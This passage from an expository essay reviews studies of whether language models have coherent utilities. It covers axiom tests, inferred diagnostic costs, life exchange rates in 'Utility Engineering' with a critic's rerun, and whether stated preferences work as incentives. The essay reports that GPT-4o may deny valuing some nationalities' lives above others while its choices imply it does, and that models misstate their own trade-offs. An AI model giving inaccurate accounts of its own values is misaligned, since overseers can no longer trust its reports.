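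In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) directly tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms with purpose-built questions. Across several model families, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. Models without this step often failed basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues concluded that estimating utilities for them makes little sense. They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum.

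This is very close to textbook behaviour, which may be because the model learned the rule from textbooks. A model that has learned to calculate expected values can do so for any question about money without having a stable attitude to risk. The pattern was also easy to disturb. When the prompt told Qwen3 to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Qwen3 also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, a case the four axioms don't cover because they assume the probabilities are given.

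Medical decisions give a more realistic test. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient records and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate conversations, they asked the same models how likely the disease was. They used the decisions and probabilities to infer how heavily each model seemed to penalize a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral.

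Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs 5 and deferring costs 0.4. The expected costs are then:

| Chance of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Someone with these costs rules out the disease in the first case, defers in the second and diagnoses it in the third. Yamin and colleagues use a logistic formula to allow for errors in the decisions. They fix the noise scale at one, as the Bradley–Terry model does, so only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

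Across four diagnostic problems, the fitted costs implied the model's actual decision in 61.3% to 82.2% of cases, depending on the model. The costs that the models stated when asked implied the actual decision in only 24.2% to 60.4% of cases. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions, but a gap this large still suggests that the models describe their own trade-offs badly. In some settings the models deferred nearly every time, which is easy for a cost function to match and reveals little about the other two costs.

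Adding a probability to the prompt, either the true one or the model's own earlier estimate, raised the match to between 85% and 100%. But the researchers had to fit new penalties to get this result, because the ratios had also changed, and the models now behaved as though deferring carried a larger penalty. So a model can come close to maximising expected utility under each prompt without having one utility function across prompts.

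Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their implied ratios towards the target, but many ratios stopped short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. Anyone who wants a model to act on a patient's utilities would need to check its decisions, even after stating those utilities in the prompt.

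### Exchange rates between lives

The most disturbing numbers in *Utility Engineering* compare human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about saving different numbers of people from various groups, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each group:

u(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the number of people from one group who must be rescued to equal the utility of rescuing one person from the other. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life roughly ten Christian lives. When asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

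Logarithms make these ratios very sensitive to differences in utility. If both groups have the same a, the exchange rate is the exponential of the difference in b divided by a. With a = 0.5, a difference of 0.35 in utility gives a rate of two to one, and a difference of 1.15 gives ten to one. If the two groups have different slopes, the rate also depends on how many people are at stake. With u(N) = ln(N) for one group and 0.5 ln(N) for the other, one life in the first group equals one in the second, but ten lives in the first equal a hundred in the second.

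A critic who reran the experiment with the released code found that much of the effect depended on the wording. The original question offers two outcomes, such as 600 Christians being saved or 500 Muslims being saved, but leaves out what happens to the other group. The critic rewrote the options so that saving either group meant the other group died. GPT-4o's exchange rate then fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, and from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

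The critic suggested that the model may have been comparing two pieces of news. Hearing that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good news, since malaria is common there and often kills. From the same report about someone in the United States, we would also learn that an American had caught malaria, which is rare there and might mean an outbreak. Someone could therefore prefer the first report without valuing Nigerian lives more than American lives.

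Mazeika replied that the question was meant to work this way. The model was supposed to evaluate the state of the world each report implied, and adding deaths to the options changes those states, so the utilities needn't stay the same. As for malaria, the actual question mentioned only terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. Mazeika agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and added that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. Mazeika still thinks the models have utilities in a meaningful sense, but that these depend on how much computation goes into the answer.

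The reply is right that the two questions describe different situations, but its points also support most of the objection to the exchange rates. If a utility includes everything that a report implies about the world, the ratio between two such utilities doesn't measure how much the model values one life relative to another. And if the ratio moves towards one when the model thinks for longer, a developer has no obvious reason to assume that the quick answer reflects the model's real values.

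*Utility Engineering* had tested for sensitivity to wording and reported that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options. But a correlation over a long list of outcomes can stay high while one ratio changes a great deal. With a = 0.5, lowering one group's curve by 0.9 changes its exchange rate sixfold, and 0.9 is a modest shift when utilities run from about −3 to 3. In the critic's reruns, the groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed size. The dispute is therefore again about the common unit, because a sum over people from different groups would depend on the sizes of those gaps.

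### Preferences that don't work as incentives

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to a questionnaire may predict little else about what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But both the questionnaire and the open questions record only what a model says about hypothetical cases.

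In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences affect how well a model works. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes: lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 for any model and set. By this measure, the preferences were very consistent.

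Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

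| What differed between the two prompts | Entry counted | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort or none | Plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other rows rule out the simple explanations for this result, because they show that the models could write better when told to, the judges could see the difference, and a sufficiently harmful outcome mentioned in the prompt could change the quality of the work.

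Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other contexts. Their evidence is strong for writing quality, but other kinds of behaviour may differ. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Perhaps the preferences matter when a model has to recommend or reject something, which is similar to answering the questionnaire, but not when it has to try harder.

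### Evidence about additivity itself

Few results test additivity directly, and most of the evidence is indirect. One example is the curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to numbers of lives. The curve is logarithmic, so going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to 100, and the function therefore isn't additive over lives. The researchers chose the shape of the curve, but they first fitted the individual utilities without assuming it, and they left out groups for which it fitted badly.

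Tak and colleagues found the opposite for money. Qwen3's choices between gambles fitted a utility that was almost exactly proportional to the amount won, so $200 was worth twice as much as $100 and utility was additive over dollars. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and goods, or because one took its units of utility from how often a model chose each option and the other took them from gambles. It would help to separate these explanations if a model were asked to choose between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or 100. With a logarithmic utility the two options are equally good, because ln(1) is 0 and ln(10) is half of ln(100). With a utility proportional to lives, the gamble is worth 50.5 and the certain rescue 10.

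To measure how models discount time, Mazeika and colleagues asked them to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, such as 1 / (1 + 0.1t) after t months. On that curve, waiting one month from today reduces the value by 9%, but waiting one more month after five years reduces it by only 1.4%. A sum of rewards with one fixed discount rate can't reproduce this. But every option was a single payment, so the answers don't show whether two payments are worth the sum of their separate values. The stories about Bob have the same limitation, because only the last state carries a reward.

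The medical decisions also don't test whether utility is additive across patients. Yamin and colleagues add up the losses from all the cases to measure how much a prompt improves a model's decisions, but the models saw one patient at a time and never chose between different ways of spreading errors across patients.

A direct test of additivity would need outcomes in combination. For a model's own preferences, researchers could adapt the lotteries in *Utility Engineering* into the sun-and-sandwich test. The model would choose between two lotteries, one with an even chance of a kayak with a paddle or nothing, and the other with an even chance of a kayak alone or a paddle alone. Most people who like kayaking would prefer the first, so a model with similar preferences would fail the test.

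Testing additivity doesn't require lotteries when the model estimates what a customer would pay, because Ford and colleagues assume that dollars measure differences in utility. If two airlines each offer a short and a long flight, and the customer's utility is additive over length and airline, the short flight should be worth more than the long one by the same dollar amount on both airlines. But the inconsistency that Ford and colleagues found makes the result hard to interpret. If the model's answers to two types of question about the same flights disagree by $15, a $10 departure from additivity could come from the wording of the question rather than the customer's preferences.
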